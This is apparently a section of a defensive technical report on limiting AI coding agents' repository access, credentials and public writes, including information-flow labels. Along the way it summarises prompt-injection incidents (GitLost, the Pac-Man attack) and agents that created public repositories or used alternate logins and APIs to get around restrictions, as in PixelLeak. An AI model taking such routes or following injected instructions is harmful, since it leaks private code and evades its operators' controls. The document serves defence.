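Triage is the easiest job to restrict. A workflow's author can limit the agent to approved labels and issue types, and can let it close a duplicate without posting a comment. But authors may allow more. For example, the triage example in GitHub's documentation also lets the agent add text to the issue, which triage doesn't strictly need.

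An organisation that closes a route should check that the agent still has a safe way to do its work. In PixelLeak, a ban on new repositories would have stopped the agents' workaround, but they would still have needed somewhere to put the screenshots and might have tried a gist or a file-sharing site. The standard list has an operation for this, which saves images on a separate branch of the same repository.

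### Which agents the argument covers

The argument applies to any agent that can read private data and write where outsiders can read, but it matters much more for some agents than for others. A triage agent that can only choose from eight labels could slowly leak a key but not, in practice, a codebase. An agent that fixes bugs, reviews code or writes documentation in a public repository can leak a whole file in one write if it can read private files.

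The hardest case is an agent that writes a public manual for a private product. It has to read the private code to describe the product correctly, then publish text based on what it read, so blocking either step would make the job impossible. The company wants the manual to reveal some facts about the code and keep others private.

Most agents don't need that combination. If an agent can read private repositories only because its login or token is broader than the task requires, the company can remove that access and the agent can still do its job.

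## What does limiting an agent to certain repositories achieve?

An agent can't leak code from a repository it can't read, and it can't make private code public if only people who already have access to that code can see what it writes. Restricting the agent's repository access enforces these limits outside the model, so they still apply when the model follows a stranger's instructions. A limit on reading would have stopped GitLost, but stopping PixelLeak would have required a limit on writing.

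### What each credential covers

The agent's credential sets the outer boundary. Settings in the agent's software can narrow that boundary but can't widen it.

A developer's full login is the broadest credential, because it gives access to every private repository the developer can open and can be used to comment on almost any public project. A classic personal access token with the "repo" permission is nearly as broad, because its owner can't restrict it to particular repositories.

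A fine-grained token lets the owner select specific repositories and set each permission separately. For an agent that only reads, GitHub suggests read permission for code, issues and pull requests. The owner can also choose "All repositories", which automatically extends the token's access to repositories created later.

A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub. An owner installs it on chosen repositories. According to rig-research's *Cross-repo Actions access* (2026), an unofficial guide, a workflow uses the app's private key to obtain a token that lasts one hour, and the workflow's author can limit the token to a list of repositories. The list is optional, so an author who forgets it may get a token for everything the app can reach under that owner. For work across several repositories, GitHub prefers apps to personal tokens because it revokes an app's tokens automatically.

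The workflow's own token is the narrowest credential, limited to a single repository. According to GitHub, an author who wants the agent to work across repositories has to supply another credential, and a personal token needs explicit access to any private repository involved.

None of these lists stops an agent from reading public repositories. They differ in what the agent can write there.

| Credential | Private repositories it reaches | Public repositories outside that list |
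|---|---|---|
| Developer's full login | All that the developer can open | Read, comment, open issues, fork |
| Classic token with "repo" | All that the owner can open | Read, comment, open issues, fork |
| Fine-grained token | Selected ones, or all under one owner | Normally read only |
| GitHub App token | Those where the owner installed the app, or a shorter list | Normally read only |
| Workflow token | The workflow's own, if it is private | Normally read only |

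Reading a public repository doesn't leak private code, but it can expose the agent to a stranger's instructions. Limiting an agent's token to certain repositories therefore reduces what the agent can steal after a prompt injection more than it reduces the chance of an injection.

A narrow token also works only if the agent has no broader credential. Suppose a developer gives the GitHub MCP server a token for one repository, but gh on the same laptop is still logged in to the full account. An agent that can run commands can use gh instead.

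### One repository per session

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, who staged the Pac-Man attack, propose a rule that lets the agent access only one repository per session. Their company's product, Guardrails, enforces the rule. Before each action on a repository, it compares the repository's name and owner with those in the session's earlier requests, and it blocks the action if either differs.

In the Pac-Man attack, the rule would have stopped the agent when it tried to move from the public game repository to a private one, because the names didn't match. The planted issue could still have made the agent open a pointless pull request in the game repository, but the agent would have had no private files to put in it.

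Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that token permissions are often too rigid. Their rule is more convenient for a developer with forty repositories, who can keep one broad token and work in a different repository each session. But that token still grants broad access, and the rule applies only to requests that pass through Guardrails.

The rule also compares repository names without checking who can read each repository. It would therefore stop an agent from copying a public bug report into a private tracker, which leaks nothing, but let it post a password in the one repository it was using. Some actions, such as creating a gist, don't name a repository, so they need a separate rule. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner publish the rule without measuring how much ordinary work it blocks.

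### Limits on hosted agents

Vendors can build a similar limit into a hosted agent. GitHub lets Copilot cloud agent write only to the repository where its task began, and also restricts where it can push within that repository. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, an account of an attack on the agent, that Copilot pushes to a feature branch, separate from the main version. Anthropic has said that for Claude Code on the web, the server that holds the GitHub credential accepts pushes only to the session's working branch.

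Limiting an agent to certain branches protects the main branch from a bad change, because somebody still has to merge the agent's work. It doesn't keep code private, since anyone can read every branch of a public repository, so of the two limits, only the one on repositories affects leaks.

A push can also start other programs that the limit doesn't cover. Khan points out that Copilot could edit workflow files, and that workflows on a feature branch run with more privileges than those from an outsider's fork. GitHub required a person to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but when Khan examined the agent, someone else could still trigger a workflow Copilot had written. An agent confined to one branch might therefore have written a script that later ran with the repository's secrets.

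### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing. An agent there has no write credential, so it has to ask for each write as a safe output. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and its security documentation describe the process:

1. The agent runs in a job with read-only access to GitHub. The workflow deletes the Git credentials after copying the repository to the machine, so the agent can't push directly.
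2. To write something, the agent sends a structured request to a gateway, such as a title and text for a new issue. The gateway checks the request's format and saves it to a file.
3. After the agent finishes, a detection job examines the saved requests. This job uses a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and can stop the workflow. It has no write permission either.
4. A separate writing job checks the number of requests, cleans the text and checks the target repository.
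5. If a request passes, the writing job carries it out with its own token.

By default, the writing job accepts requests only for the workflow's own repository. The workflow's author can name a different target or list several for the agent to choose from. A list for one kind of write replaces the general list for that kind. For example, if the general list contains repositories A and B but the list for issues contains only C, the agent can comment in A and B but can open issues only in C.

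A workflow author can also set the target to an asterisk, which lets the agent choose any repository while it runs. GitHub suggests this for a workflow that sends issues to different projects depending on their content. The token used for writing is then the main limit on where the agent's text can go, so a list of allowed repositories is safer whenever the author knows the possible destinations.

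These lists restrict where an agent can write, but not what it writes there. GitHub's specification describes a case where an agent creates a folder disguised as a copy of another repository, so that the job that does the writing pushes files from the wrong place. GitHub has added several checks against this, but acknowledges that the agent still controls what gets pushed, as with any safe output.

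The October 2026 edition of the specification also puts restrictions on private workflows writing to places the public can read, unless the author opts out. An optional "strict mode" rejects the opt-out. This protection seems fairly new, or at least newly documented, because the edition GitHub published in May didn't list private-to-public exposure among its threats.

### Which combinations can leak

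Whether an agent can leak private code depends on the combination of repositories it can read and repositories it can write to. In the table, "own repository" means the one where the task started, and "any repository" includes new ones that the agent creates. The table leaves out credentials and other private data on the machine.

| The agent can read | It can write only to its own repository | It can write to any repository |
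|---|---|---|
| One public repository | No leak: it has no private code | No leak: it has no private code |
| One private repository | No leak: the readers are the same | **Can leak**, as in PixelLeak |
| Public and private repositories | **Can leak** if its own repository is public, as in GitLost | **Can leak**, as in the Pac-Man attack |

Limiting the agent's write access to a single repository makes the middle row safe, but not the bottom row. Removing the private repositories from its read access makes every case safe.

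The bottom row is also risky when all the repositories are private, if they have different readers. With R(A) again standing for the people who can read A, an agent's scope is safe if

R(B) ⊆ R(A) for every A it can read and every B it can write to.

In other words, everyone who can read anything the agent writes must already be able to read everything the agent reads.

Suppose an agent can read and write the payment repository, which has 12 readers, and a fraud-detection repository, which has 8. Five people can read both. If the agent describes a fraud rule in a payment pull request, it exposes the rule to seven people who weren't allowed to see it. If it quotes payment code in the fraud repository, it exposes the code to three. To be safe, the agent would have to write somewhere that only the five people with access to both can read. Each repository added to an agent's read access may therefore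 leave it fewer places where it can safely write.

### Why a write limit wouldn't have stopped GitLost

In GitLost, the agent commented on an issue in the workflow's own repository, which is where safe outputs go by default. A stricter list of target repositories would not have stopped the comment, because the workflow's author had allowed the agent to write there. The author could have forbidden comments altogether, but then the agent couldn't have answered issues.

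Restricting the reading tools to the current repository would have stopped the attack, because the request for the private README would have failed whatever instructions the issue contained. Leaving out the extra credential would have had the same effect. Nobody seems to have rerun the attack with these settings, so this conclusion rests on GitHub's documentation of them.

In PixelLeak, by contrast, the agents were working on code in the private repositories and had to read it, so a read limit wouldn't have helped. A limit on writing to any other repository would have stopped them from creating public ones for their screenshots. As a rule, an agent needs a read limit when its task starts in a public repository and a write limit when the task starts in a private one.

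GitHub's *Example*, a guide to running agents on open-source projects, recommends an agent that sorts new issues and can see posts from some outsiders. This requires the maintainer to lower the filter that, according to GitHub, normally hides outsiders' posts from agents in public repositories. GitHub argues that this is safe because the system blocks any kind of write that the agent's author hasn't declared. That stops the agent from merging a pull request when it should only comment, but the agent can still put private code in a comment it is allowed to post, as happened in GitLost. GitHub's argument is sound only if the agent has nothing private to read.

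### The setting that limits reading

In Agentic Workflows, a setting called `allowed-repos` restricts what the agent's GitHub tools can read. Its options, as GitHub lists them, are:

| Value | What the tools can read | Would it have stopped GitLost? |
|---|---|---|
| "all" (the default) | Everything the credential allows | No |
| "public" | Public repositories only | Yes |
| "current" | The workflow's own repository | Yes |
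| A list of names or patterns | The repositories that match | Only if the list left out the private one |

The default becomes dangerous only when someone adds a credential with broader access than the ordinary workflow token, because the tools can then read everything that credential covers.

Patterns can also be too broad. *Example* uses the pattern `myorg/*` to show how to prevent unnecessary reads, but this pattern allows every repository in an organisation. Both repositories in GitLost belonged to the same organisation, so the pattern would not have stopped the attack.

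The setting covers only the GitHub tools. A workflow can also copy another repository's files onto the machine before the agent starts, and the agent can then open them like any local file. An author who sets `allowed-repos` to "current" but copies in a private repository has therefore left that code in view. (Confusingly, the list of permitted write targets has the same name, `allowed-repos`, so an author can restrict writing and believe that reading is restricted too.)

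GitHub has closed part of this gap. Under its *Checkout Behavior Specification* (2026), a workflow can choose at run time which repositories to copy, up to ten by default. A workflow in a public repository can't copy private ones this way, even with a token that could read them, so the protection doesn't depend on the author remembering to narrow the token. But the rule doesn't apply to repositories that the author names in advance, or to files that the agent fetches with its GitHub tools, as in GitLost.

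### What a repository limit leaves open

An agent limited to one public repository can still publish secrets from the machine it runs on, as Comment and Control showed. An agent that can read private code but can't post anything may still leak some of it through public workflow logs, which GitHub's specification lists as a place where private data can end up, for instance in an error message.

If a limit applies to one session at a time, an agent can still carry private data from one session to another in saved notes, which Lampson's rule against memory would forbid. For example, if an agent works in a private repository one day and a public one the next, Invariant's rule would allow both sessions because each involves only one repository.

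GitHub separates saved memory by how far it trusts the content that each run can see. A run that reads strangers' posts can't alter the notes used by a run that reads only approved content, so an attacker can't plant false notes there. GitHub designed this separation to prevent tampering, not to keep the notes secret, and the less trusted run receives a copy of the more trusted run's notes. If the more trusted run had a credential for private repositories and saved something from them, the less trusted run, which answers strangers, could read it.

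Agentic Workflows can also store memory in a comment on an issue or pull request. The workflow copies the comment into a file, the agent edits the file, and the writing job updates the comment. If the thread is public, anyone can read the comment, so saving memory there is a public write.

Finally, a public repository can contain things the public can't see, such as draft releases, draft security advisories and alerts about unfixed vulnerabilities. An agent may be able to read these without leaving the repository, and could then describe an unfixed flaw in a public comment. GitHub's default reading tools don't include the ones for security alerts and advisories. An author can add those tools individually or by choosing "all", if the credential also allows it. Leaving them out is safer for an agent that answers the public.

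### What the limits cost

Some useful tasks need more than one repository. GitHub (2026) published an example from a member of the team behind Aspire, a set of Microsoft tools for building distributed applications. The ten-person team keeps the product's code in one repository and its documentation site in another. Writers used to notice a new feature weeks after its release and then had to ask the engineers how it worked.

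Now a workflow starts whenever someone merges a change to the product. An ordinary script works out which release the change belongs to and therefore which documentation branch to use. The agent reads the change and decides whether users need to know about it. If so, it writes the documentation and requests a draft pull request, which the writing job opens in the documentation repository. An engineer who reviewed the original feature then checks the text.

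From 3 May to 2 June 2026, the workflow ran 396 times and produced 82 documentation pull requests, about one for every five changes. The team merged all of them, at a median of 44.8 hours after the product change. With an earlier, less accurate version of the instructions, the team closed 9 of 69 pull requests without merging them. These figures come from the team's own post promoting the system, and they don't include a measured delay from before the team used the workflow.

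Limiting each session to one repository would have blocked all 82 pull requests, because each one drew on the product repository and went to the documentation repository. But both repositories are public, so moving code between them couldn't leak anything.

The team used a narrower arrangement, with a GitHub App token that covers only the two repositories. The agent can request pull requests only in the documentation repository, where it can target only the main and release branches and can't change certain sensitive files. The reading setting, however, allows every repository under Microsoft's name, so only the token keeps the agent away from Microsoft's other private code. If somebody later replaced it with a broader token, the reading setting wouldn't keep the agent out.

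This arrangement required the team to create the app and look after its keys. The writing job also had trouble finding the documentation repository on the machine. The team solved this by copying the repository there twice, a step that it says wasn't obvious from GitHub's instructions. Even experienced users can misread these settings. For example, a note in the team's published configuration wrongly describes the filter on outsiders' posts as a check on the workflow's software components.

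The same setup would be much riskier if the product's code were private and only its manual were public. Opening the pull request as a draft wouldn't help, because anyone can read a draft in a public repository before the engineer has checked it. The team could have the agent write its drafts in a private copy of the documentation repository and have an engineer move the approved text to the public one, but that would add a manual step to each of the 82 pull requests.

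## Can an organisation forbid public writes altogether?

A company can forbid nearly all public writes on GitHub from accounts it manages, but it can't forbid them from an employee's personal account. In 93 per cent of the PixelLeak cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so rules covering only the company's GitHub organisation would not have prevented those cases.

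### Rules inside the organisation

An organisation's owners can stop members from creating public repositories in it. According to GitHub's *Restricting repository creation in your organization*, the rule also covers GitHub Apps, so it applies to an agent with its own identity as well as one using a member's login. A company needs GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the plan for large customers, to forbid public repositories while allowing private ones. On other plans, it has to stop members from creating any repositories. Owners are exempt, and so is any agent using an owner's login.

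This rule applies only when someone creates a repository. A member could still create a private one and make it public afterwards, the same two steps the Shai-Hulud worm used. A second rule, described in GitHub's *Restricting repository visibility changes in your organization*, lets only owners change who can read a repository. The Open Source Security Foundation's *non_admins_can_create_public_repositories* recommends using both rules together. A company with several organisations can impose both rules on all of them at once.

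Organisations can also forbid forking. GitHub's *Managing the forking policy for your organization* says that new organisations forbid forks of private and internal repositories by default. This helps owners keep track of copies but does little to prevent public writes. A fork of a private repository is also private, and an agent that can read the code can copy it into a new repository without forking.

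None of these rules affects an organisation's existing public repositories. An agent with the right permissions can still push a branch or post a comment there.

### An agent on a laptop

Suppose a developer named Dana works for a company that has turned on all three rules for its GitHub organisation, "acme". Dana asks an agent on her laptop to show reviewers a change to a private page. The agent decides to put its screenshots in a public repository.

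1. The agent asks GitHub to create a public repository in acme. GitHub refuses because of the first rule.
2. The agent creates a private repository in acme, if members may do so, and asks GitHub to make it public. GitHub refuses because of the second rule.
3. The agent asks GitHub to create a public repository under Dana's own username. GitHub accepts, because acme's rules cover only what acme owns.

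The agent can use the same login for all three requests. GitHub notes that many people use one personal account for both paid work and open-source projects, and suggests that anyone with several combine them. The login that lets the agent read acme's private code may therefore also let it publish under Dana's name. Requiring employees to sign in through the company's identity system doesn't change this, because they still use their personal accounts, which GitHub links to their work identities.

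A token limited to acme's repositories would stop the third request, but only if the agent can't find a broader login on the laptop.

### Accounts that the company manages

GitHub sells a stricter arrangement called Enterprise Managed Users, in which an employer creates its employees' accounts and controls how they sign in. According to GitHub's current documentation, these accounts "cannot create public content or contribute to repositories outside the enterprise". They also can't create gists, even secret ones, according to a 2024 edition of GitHub's *About types of enterprises*. Websites they publish through GitHub Pages, GitHub's web publishing service, are always private.

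If Dana has only a managed account, GitHub refuses the third request too. She can still create private repositories under her managed username unless the company forbids it. GitHub's *Enforcing repository management policies in your enterprise* says that a company can forbid this only for managed accounts, and that it can view and temporarily access any repositories these users create.

But Dana may also have a personal account, with its login saved on the same laptop. That account can't open acme's private repositories on GitHub, but the agent can read the code with the managed account, or from the copy on the disk, and publish it with the personal account.

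| What the agent tries | Personal account, with acme's rules on | Managed account only | Managed account, with a personal login on the same laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a public repository in acme | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Make a private acme repository public | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Create a public repository under the developer's name | Accepted | Refused | Accepted with the personal login |
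| Create a gist | Accepted | Refused | Accepted with the personal login |
| Comment on a stranger's public project | Accepted | Refused | Accepted with the personal login |

### What GitLab offers

A company that runs its own GitLab server can restrict the "public" visibility level so that only administrators can create public projects, groups and snippets. However, GitLab's *Control access and visibility* says this restriction doesn't apply to projects under a user's own name, so the equivalent of Dana's third request would still work. The company can prevent this for contractors by marking them as "external users", who can't create personal projects.

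GitLab.com, the version that GitLab runs, has something closer to managed accounts. Once a company proves that it owns an email domain, GitLab gives it control of accounts with addresses at that domain. GitLab's *Enterprise users* says the company can stop these users from creating personal snippets and limit how many personal projects they have. A limit of zero would presumably stop the third request. But the page lists no ban on contributing to other people's projects, and the company can't control an account that an employee registered with a personal email address.

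GitLab customers can also prevent people from forking a project outside the company's group. The old GitLab proposal *Allow group owners to disable projects forking outside of GMA-group* described the danger as an employee forking or cloning a project into a personal space and accidentally exposing the code. A ban on forks prevents only the forking, since anyone with a clone can still push it to a new project.

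### Keeping personal logins away from the agent

A company can use a GitHub feature to block personal GitHub accounts on its network. The company sends all traffic through a proxy that can read and edit encrypted requests, and the proxy adds the company's identifier to each request to GitHub. GitHub then refuses any request that uses an account or token from outside the company. GitHub says this works for the website, the API, gh, and Git over HTTPS. An agent can still download public code without logging in. GitHub says one purpose of the feature is to prevent both deliberate and accidental leaks (*Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available*, 2025).

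The block works only for companies with managed accounts. It doesn't cover Git over SSH, another common way to push code, so the company has to block SSH connections to GitHub separately. Codespaces, GitHub's online development machines, also need a separate block. If Dana takes her laptop home and connects without the company's proxy, her personal login works again.

The company can instead give the agent its own machine, or a container, which is an isolated environment on the same computer. If the container holds only the managed login, the agent has no personal account to use. But developers may share their home folder or SSH keys with the container for convenience, which gives the agent access to the personal login. An agent that controls the developer's ordinary browser may also find a personal account signed in there.

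Administrators can also lock the agent's settings. In Claude Code, for example, a company can install a settings file that overrides the developer's own and blocks certain commands. The file could block the gh command for creating a repository, but the agent might send the same request directly to GitHub's API or run a program such as gitshot, which creates the repository itself. The settings also don't apply to any other agent the developer installs. Requiring the developer to approve each command is broader, but it relies on them noticing where the command will publish something.

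Removing the personal login is the stronger defence, as it is for the credentials on a runner.

Even if an organisation blocks all public writes on GitHub, code can still be posted elsewhere on the internet, including the file-sharing site that gitshot falls back on. Employees also publish whole applications through other services, which a code host's settings can't control. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible items containing sensitive corporate data, among 380,000 built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify.

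### What a ban costs

Many employees need to write in public. A developer who finds a bug in an open-source library has to report it somewhere its maintainers can see, and a company that has fixed the library may want to contribute the fix to avoid maintaining a private copy. Some companies also develop their own products in public, as GitLab does with its main project, so a ban would stop their ordinary work.

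GitHub doesn't recommend managed accounts for everyone. Its *Not just flightless birds* (2022) says that personal accounts may suit companies whose developers regularly contribute to open source at work. GitHub also quotes a customer, Niek Palm, whose company decided against managed accounts because its developers would have needed separate accounts for open-source work. To switch, a company whose staff use personal accounts also has to migrate to a new enterprise account.

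The usual compromise is to give employees a managed account for private code and a personal account for public projects. GitHub's guide for companies adopting managed accounts, *Getting started with Enterprise Managed Users*, points developers to instructions for using several accounts on the command line. But GitHub also warns that regularly switching between accounts can make it easier to leak internal code by mistake. An agent poses a greater risk than a person choosing the wrong account, because it has access to both logins while it looks for a way to finish the task.

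The two identities are therefore much safer on separate machines, or at least in properly isolated containers. The private machine has the company's code and the managed login, while the public machine has the personal login and only public code. No agent on either machine can then both read private code and post in public.

GitHub's network block can support this arrangement. The company can run a "work" network that allows only managed accounts, and an "open source" network without that restriction for the staff who need it. It can also exempt particular groups of devices.

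Someone still has to move approved fixes from the private machine to the public one without the private branch's history. This extra step is tolerable if a few employees contribute to open source once a month. A company that does most of its work in public would do better to isolate its few private repositories and let everyone else work normally.

### What a company can find afterwards

If prevention fails, the company's audit log may show what happened, depending on the type of account. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Enterprise Managed Users*, a company can audit everything its managed users do on GitHub, but it can audit what people do with personal accounts only inside the enterprise.

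The network block also leaves a record, because GitHub adds an event to the company's log when it refuses a request from an outside account. For privacy reasons, the event doesn't name the account, but it can include an IP address if the company has turned that on. The company can also check its own proxy logs to find which device sent the request.

A security team can also search employees' personal accounts for company material, as Glow recommends. This search can find material in public repositories and release files, but not in secret gists or in accounts the team doesn't know about. It may also miss a repository that the agent created and later deleted, which somebody could have copied in the meantime.

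Coding agents leave records of their work on the developer's machine, and these may supply some of the missing information. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes a tool that finds them for Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI. If the records include the agent's commands, they could show that it created a repository under a personal username, which GitHub's company log would miss. They are also useful to an attacker who gets into the machine, so a company that keeps them for investigations has to protect them.

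This searching affects employees' privacy. A personal account may show a developer's political projects, volunteer work or preparation for another job, and the agent's records may include private conversations. A company can reduce the intrusion by searching public accounts only for its own product names and code, and by opening an agent's records only to investigate a particular leak. It also has less reason to look at personal projects that employees keep off their work laptops.

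## Can a system track private data and block only the writes that would expose it?

Yes, but only if the system tracks everything the agent reads. The method, called information-flow control, labels data with who may read it and keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data. A label can restrict an agent based on what it has actually read, whereas a limit on repositories depends on what it could read during a task. An agent that never opens a private file can therefore still post in public. GitHub has built a version of this into Agentic Workflows, though it covers only the reads and writes that pass through one program.

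### The rule

The simplest secrecy label is a reader set. If the agent's instructions contain nothing private, its label L starts as everyone. Each time the agent reads an object, anyone who can't read that object drops out of the label. After the agent has read the objects A₁ to Aₙ,

L = R(A₁) ∩ R(A₂) ∩ … ∩ R(Aₙ).

L now contains only the people who may see everything the agent has read. The agent may write to B only if all of B's readers are among them:

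R(B) ⊆ L.

This condition is almost the same as the safety condition for an agent's scope, but it covers only what the agent *has* read, rather than every repository it *can* read.

In the payment example, a user reports a crash in the company's public library, and the agent looks for the cause in the private payment repository, which has 12 readers.

| Step | Label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
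| The agent starts | Everyone | |
| It reads the public issue | Everyone | Allowed |
| It reads a file in the payment repository | The 12 people | Allowed |
| It tries to comment on the public issue | The 12 people | **Refused**, because the public is not in the label |
| It comments inside the payment repository instead | The 12 people | Allowed |

If the agent finds the cause in the library's own code and never opens the payment file, its label stays at "everyone" and the public comment goes through.

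The check doesn't depend on the comment's content. It would refuse a plain "Thanks, we're looking into it" after the agent had read the payment file, because anything in a model's context can influence what it writes. For the same reason, an agent can't get past the check by paraphrasing the code or encoding it, as the attack on Copilot did with stolen credentials. The check also applies whether an attacker, a careless developer or the agent's own plan led to the write.

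Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model assigns each piece of data to a security class, and a policy states which classes may flow into which others. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive class that both may flow into. Data computed from two sources takes that class. When each class is a set of permitted readers, the least upper bound is the intersection of the two sets, so only the five people who can read both the payment and the fraud repositories may read something that combines the two.

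Permitted flows in Denning's model are also transitive. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C, so a system can check each step separately. The rule still works if an agent saves payment code in a file and quotes it an hour later, as long as the file keeps its label.

Denning also covered implicit flows, in which a program reveals a secret through what it does without copying it. For example, an agent might read a private security report and then mark a public issue as a vulnerability. The rule stops this because marking the issue is a write. But if an agent that normally answers within minutes stays silent because the rule blocked its reply, an observer may guess that it looked at private code, so the rule falls slightly short of noninterference.

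### How GitHub labels data

A code host would find it awkward to recompute lists of readers for every request. GitHub's system uses tags instead, as GitHub Next explains. Data from a private repository carries a tag with the repository's name, such as `private:acme/payments`, and data from a public repository carries no secrecy tag. Two rules apply:

- The agent can read an item only if the agent's label already includes all of the item's tags.
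- The agent can write to a place only if that place's label includes all of the agent's tags.

Under these rules, the agent has its tags from the start rather than gaining them as it reads, and it can't see anything outside them. An agent with the payment tag therefore can't post in public even if it never opens a payment file, so it would also fail the second run of the example. Fixed labels are easier to predict, but they lose the main advantage over a limit on repositories. GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the introduction to the software that enforces the rules, lists three modes: "strict", "filter" and "propagate". "Propagate" may mean that the label grows as the agent reads, but the introduction doesn't explain the modes.

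Tags are also less precise than reader sets. Suppose three of the payment team's 12 members have a private repository of their own. All three can already read the payment code, so copying it there leaks nothing, but the rule would block the copy because the tags don't match.

The gateway runs in a separate container from the agent and sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests an action, the gateway handles it in roughly this order:

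1. A component called a guard inspects the request and the information that comes back with the response, and assigns labels. The guard knows how GitHub works, for example that a commit on the main branch has passed review.
2. A second component, the reference monitor, compares those labels with the agent's. It treats tags as meaningless strings, so a company could add another source of data, such as Jira, by writing a new guard.
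3. The monitor allows the request, refuses it, or removes some items from the response.

Each connected service has one of two kinds of policy. The policy for a source, such as GitHub's reading tools, lists the repositories the agent may read. The policy for a write target, such as the safe outputs service, lists the tags the target accepts.

According to GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the April edition of the gateway's documentation, the software derives the list of what a write target accepts from the list of what the agent may read, so workflow authors only have to write the read list. If the agent may read "all" or "public" repositories, the write target accepts everything. If the workflow author names a private repository, the write target accepts that repository's tag. GitHub says this ensures that an agent working under the read rules can still write.

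That derivation defeats the purpose of a secrecy label because it bases the list of accepted tags on what the agent may read, when the list should depend on who can see the result. If a workflow may read `acme/payments`, its write target accepts payment data, even when the write is a comment in a public thread. On its own, this rule could almost never stop a leak. GitHub Next acknowledged in its article on the system that GitHub labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did "not yet prevent leaks to unauthorized destinations".

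### What is on by default

By July 2026, the gateway had two further rules, both on by default. The first applies when a workflow runs in a public repository, and lets its GitHub tools read only public repositories, even if the token could open private ones. The second, "sink-visibility enforcement", applies to write targets. The July documentation mentions this rule without defining it, but GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, groups it with the protections against private-to-public flows. The rule presumably compares the agent's tags with the visibility of the write target.

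| Default rule | Workflow in a public repository | Workflow in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Hide text from outsiders | On | Off |
| Read only public repositories | On | Off |
| Check the visibility of the write target | On, but the tools should have nothing private to expose | On |

So the current defaults seem to cover private-to-public writes, at least those that pass through the gateway.

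The forced limit on reading should also stop GitLost, because the gateway would refuse to fetch a private README for a workflow in a public repository, whatever instructions the issue contained. Noma disclosed the attack on 7 July, according to SiliconANGLE, five days before GitHub merged the change. The gateway could already enforce the rules, so the change only let workflow authors turn them off, and its description doesn't mention GitLost. GitHub may have been preparing the rules before the disclosure.

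GitHub's documentation page still lists "all" as the default for the setting that limits reading, so someone who consults only that page would expect a workflow in a public repository to be able to read any private repository its token covers. The gateway's rule is safer, but a company should check that its workflows use a recent version of the gateway before relying on it.

Checking whether a repository is public doesn't prevent leaks between private repositories. If an agent may read both the private payment and fraud repositories, the write target accepts both tags, so the agent could quote payment code to the three fraud engineers who have no access to it. A check that compares the reader sets of the source and the target would block this write.

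### Hiding text from strangers

Secrecy labels control where private data can go. The scheme's other labels, called integrity labels, record the trust level of a piece of text, and GitHub uses them to keep strangers' instructions away from the agent.

Each issue, comment or pull request starts with a trust level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has merged it. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* then applies four checks in a fixed order, and the first that matches settles the matter:

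1. If the author is on the blocked list, the agent never sees the item.
2. If the item has a "refusal" label, its trust drops to "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the item counts as at least "approved".
4. If the item has an "approval" label, it also counts as at least "approved".

The gateway removes anything below the workflow's threshold before the agent sees the response, and it logs what it removed.

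Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a public repository whose threshold is "approved". The agent can't see the issue until a maintainer reads it and adds the approval label. If a colleague then adds a refusal label because the issue mentions a security flaw, the agent can no longer see it. Maintainers can also approve an item with a thumbs-up if the workflow's author has turned that option on. Approval lets a project accept outsiders' reports one at a time, but it relies on maintainers to spot malicious ones. The GitLost issue looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive, so a busy maintainer might well have approved it.

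Public repositories get the "approved" threshold automatically, according to GitHub, while private and internal ones get none. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that until 21 March 2026, workflows that signed in with a GitHub App were exempt from the automatic threshold even in public repositories. GitHub prefers Apps as the credential for work across several repositories, so the exemption may have covered some of the workflows with access to the most private data.

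The filter checks who posted a text, which isn't always who wrote it. It treats everything in a private repository as approved. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the agent treats the customer's words as being as trustworthy as the employee's. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account also gets the maintainer's level of trust, as GitHub Next points out.

Secrecy labels protect against leaks better than integrity filtering does, because they apply whatever caused the write, while integrity filtering doesn't help with accidents such as PixelLeak. But integrity filtering also protects against attacks that leak nothing, such as tricking a reviewer into approving a planted flaw.

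### CaMeL and FIDES

In a simple system with one label for the whole agent, reading private data restricts everything the agent writes afterwards. Two research systems avoid some of these restrictions by keeping data out of the main model's context.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe the first, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, so instructions hidden in an email can't add steps to the program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each action, it checks the values used against a policy, so a private value needn't block a public write that doesn't depend on it.

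CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo, whose tasks simulate office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what the paper calls provable security, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent with no defence.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that GitHub Next cites as similar to its own approach. FIDES tracks both secrecy and integrity. It can store the result of an action in a variable that the main model passes along without reading, and the agent's label changes only if the model has to read it. Often the model needs just one fact from the variable, so it can ask an isolated model that must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which reveals at most one bit. The paper also uses AgentDojo for its evaluation.

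Neither evaluation shows how well the approach works for coding. AgentDojo has no code host, and it missed most of the attacks that worked in the live GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues. The tasks also differ, because an assistant can often plan a hotel booking from the request alone, while a coding agent has to read the error message and the source before it can choose its next step. CaMeL's method of writing the program first is therefore poorly suited to coding. If a bug fix really depends on private code, the fix also carries the private label however carefully the system handles its variables.

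### When labels spread

An agent's label can only become more restrictive during a session, because the model can't reliably forget what it has read. Suppose an agent answers 30 public issues every morning, and the fifth requires reading the private payment code. With one label for the whole session, the system would block its replies to the fifth issue and the remaining 25, even if those 25 were only about spelling mistakes in the manual.

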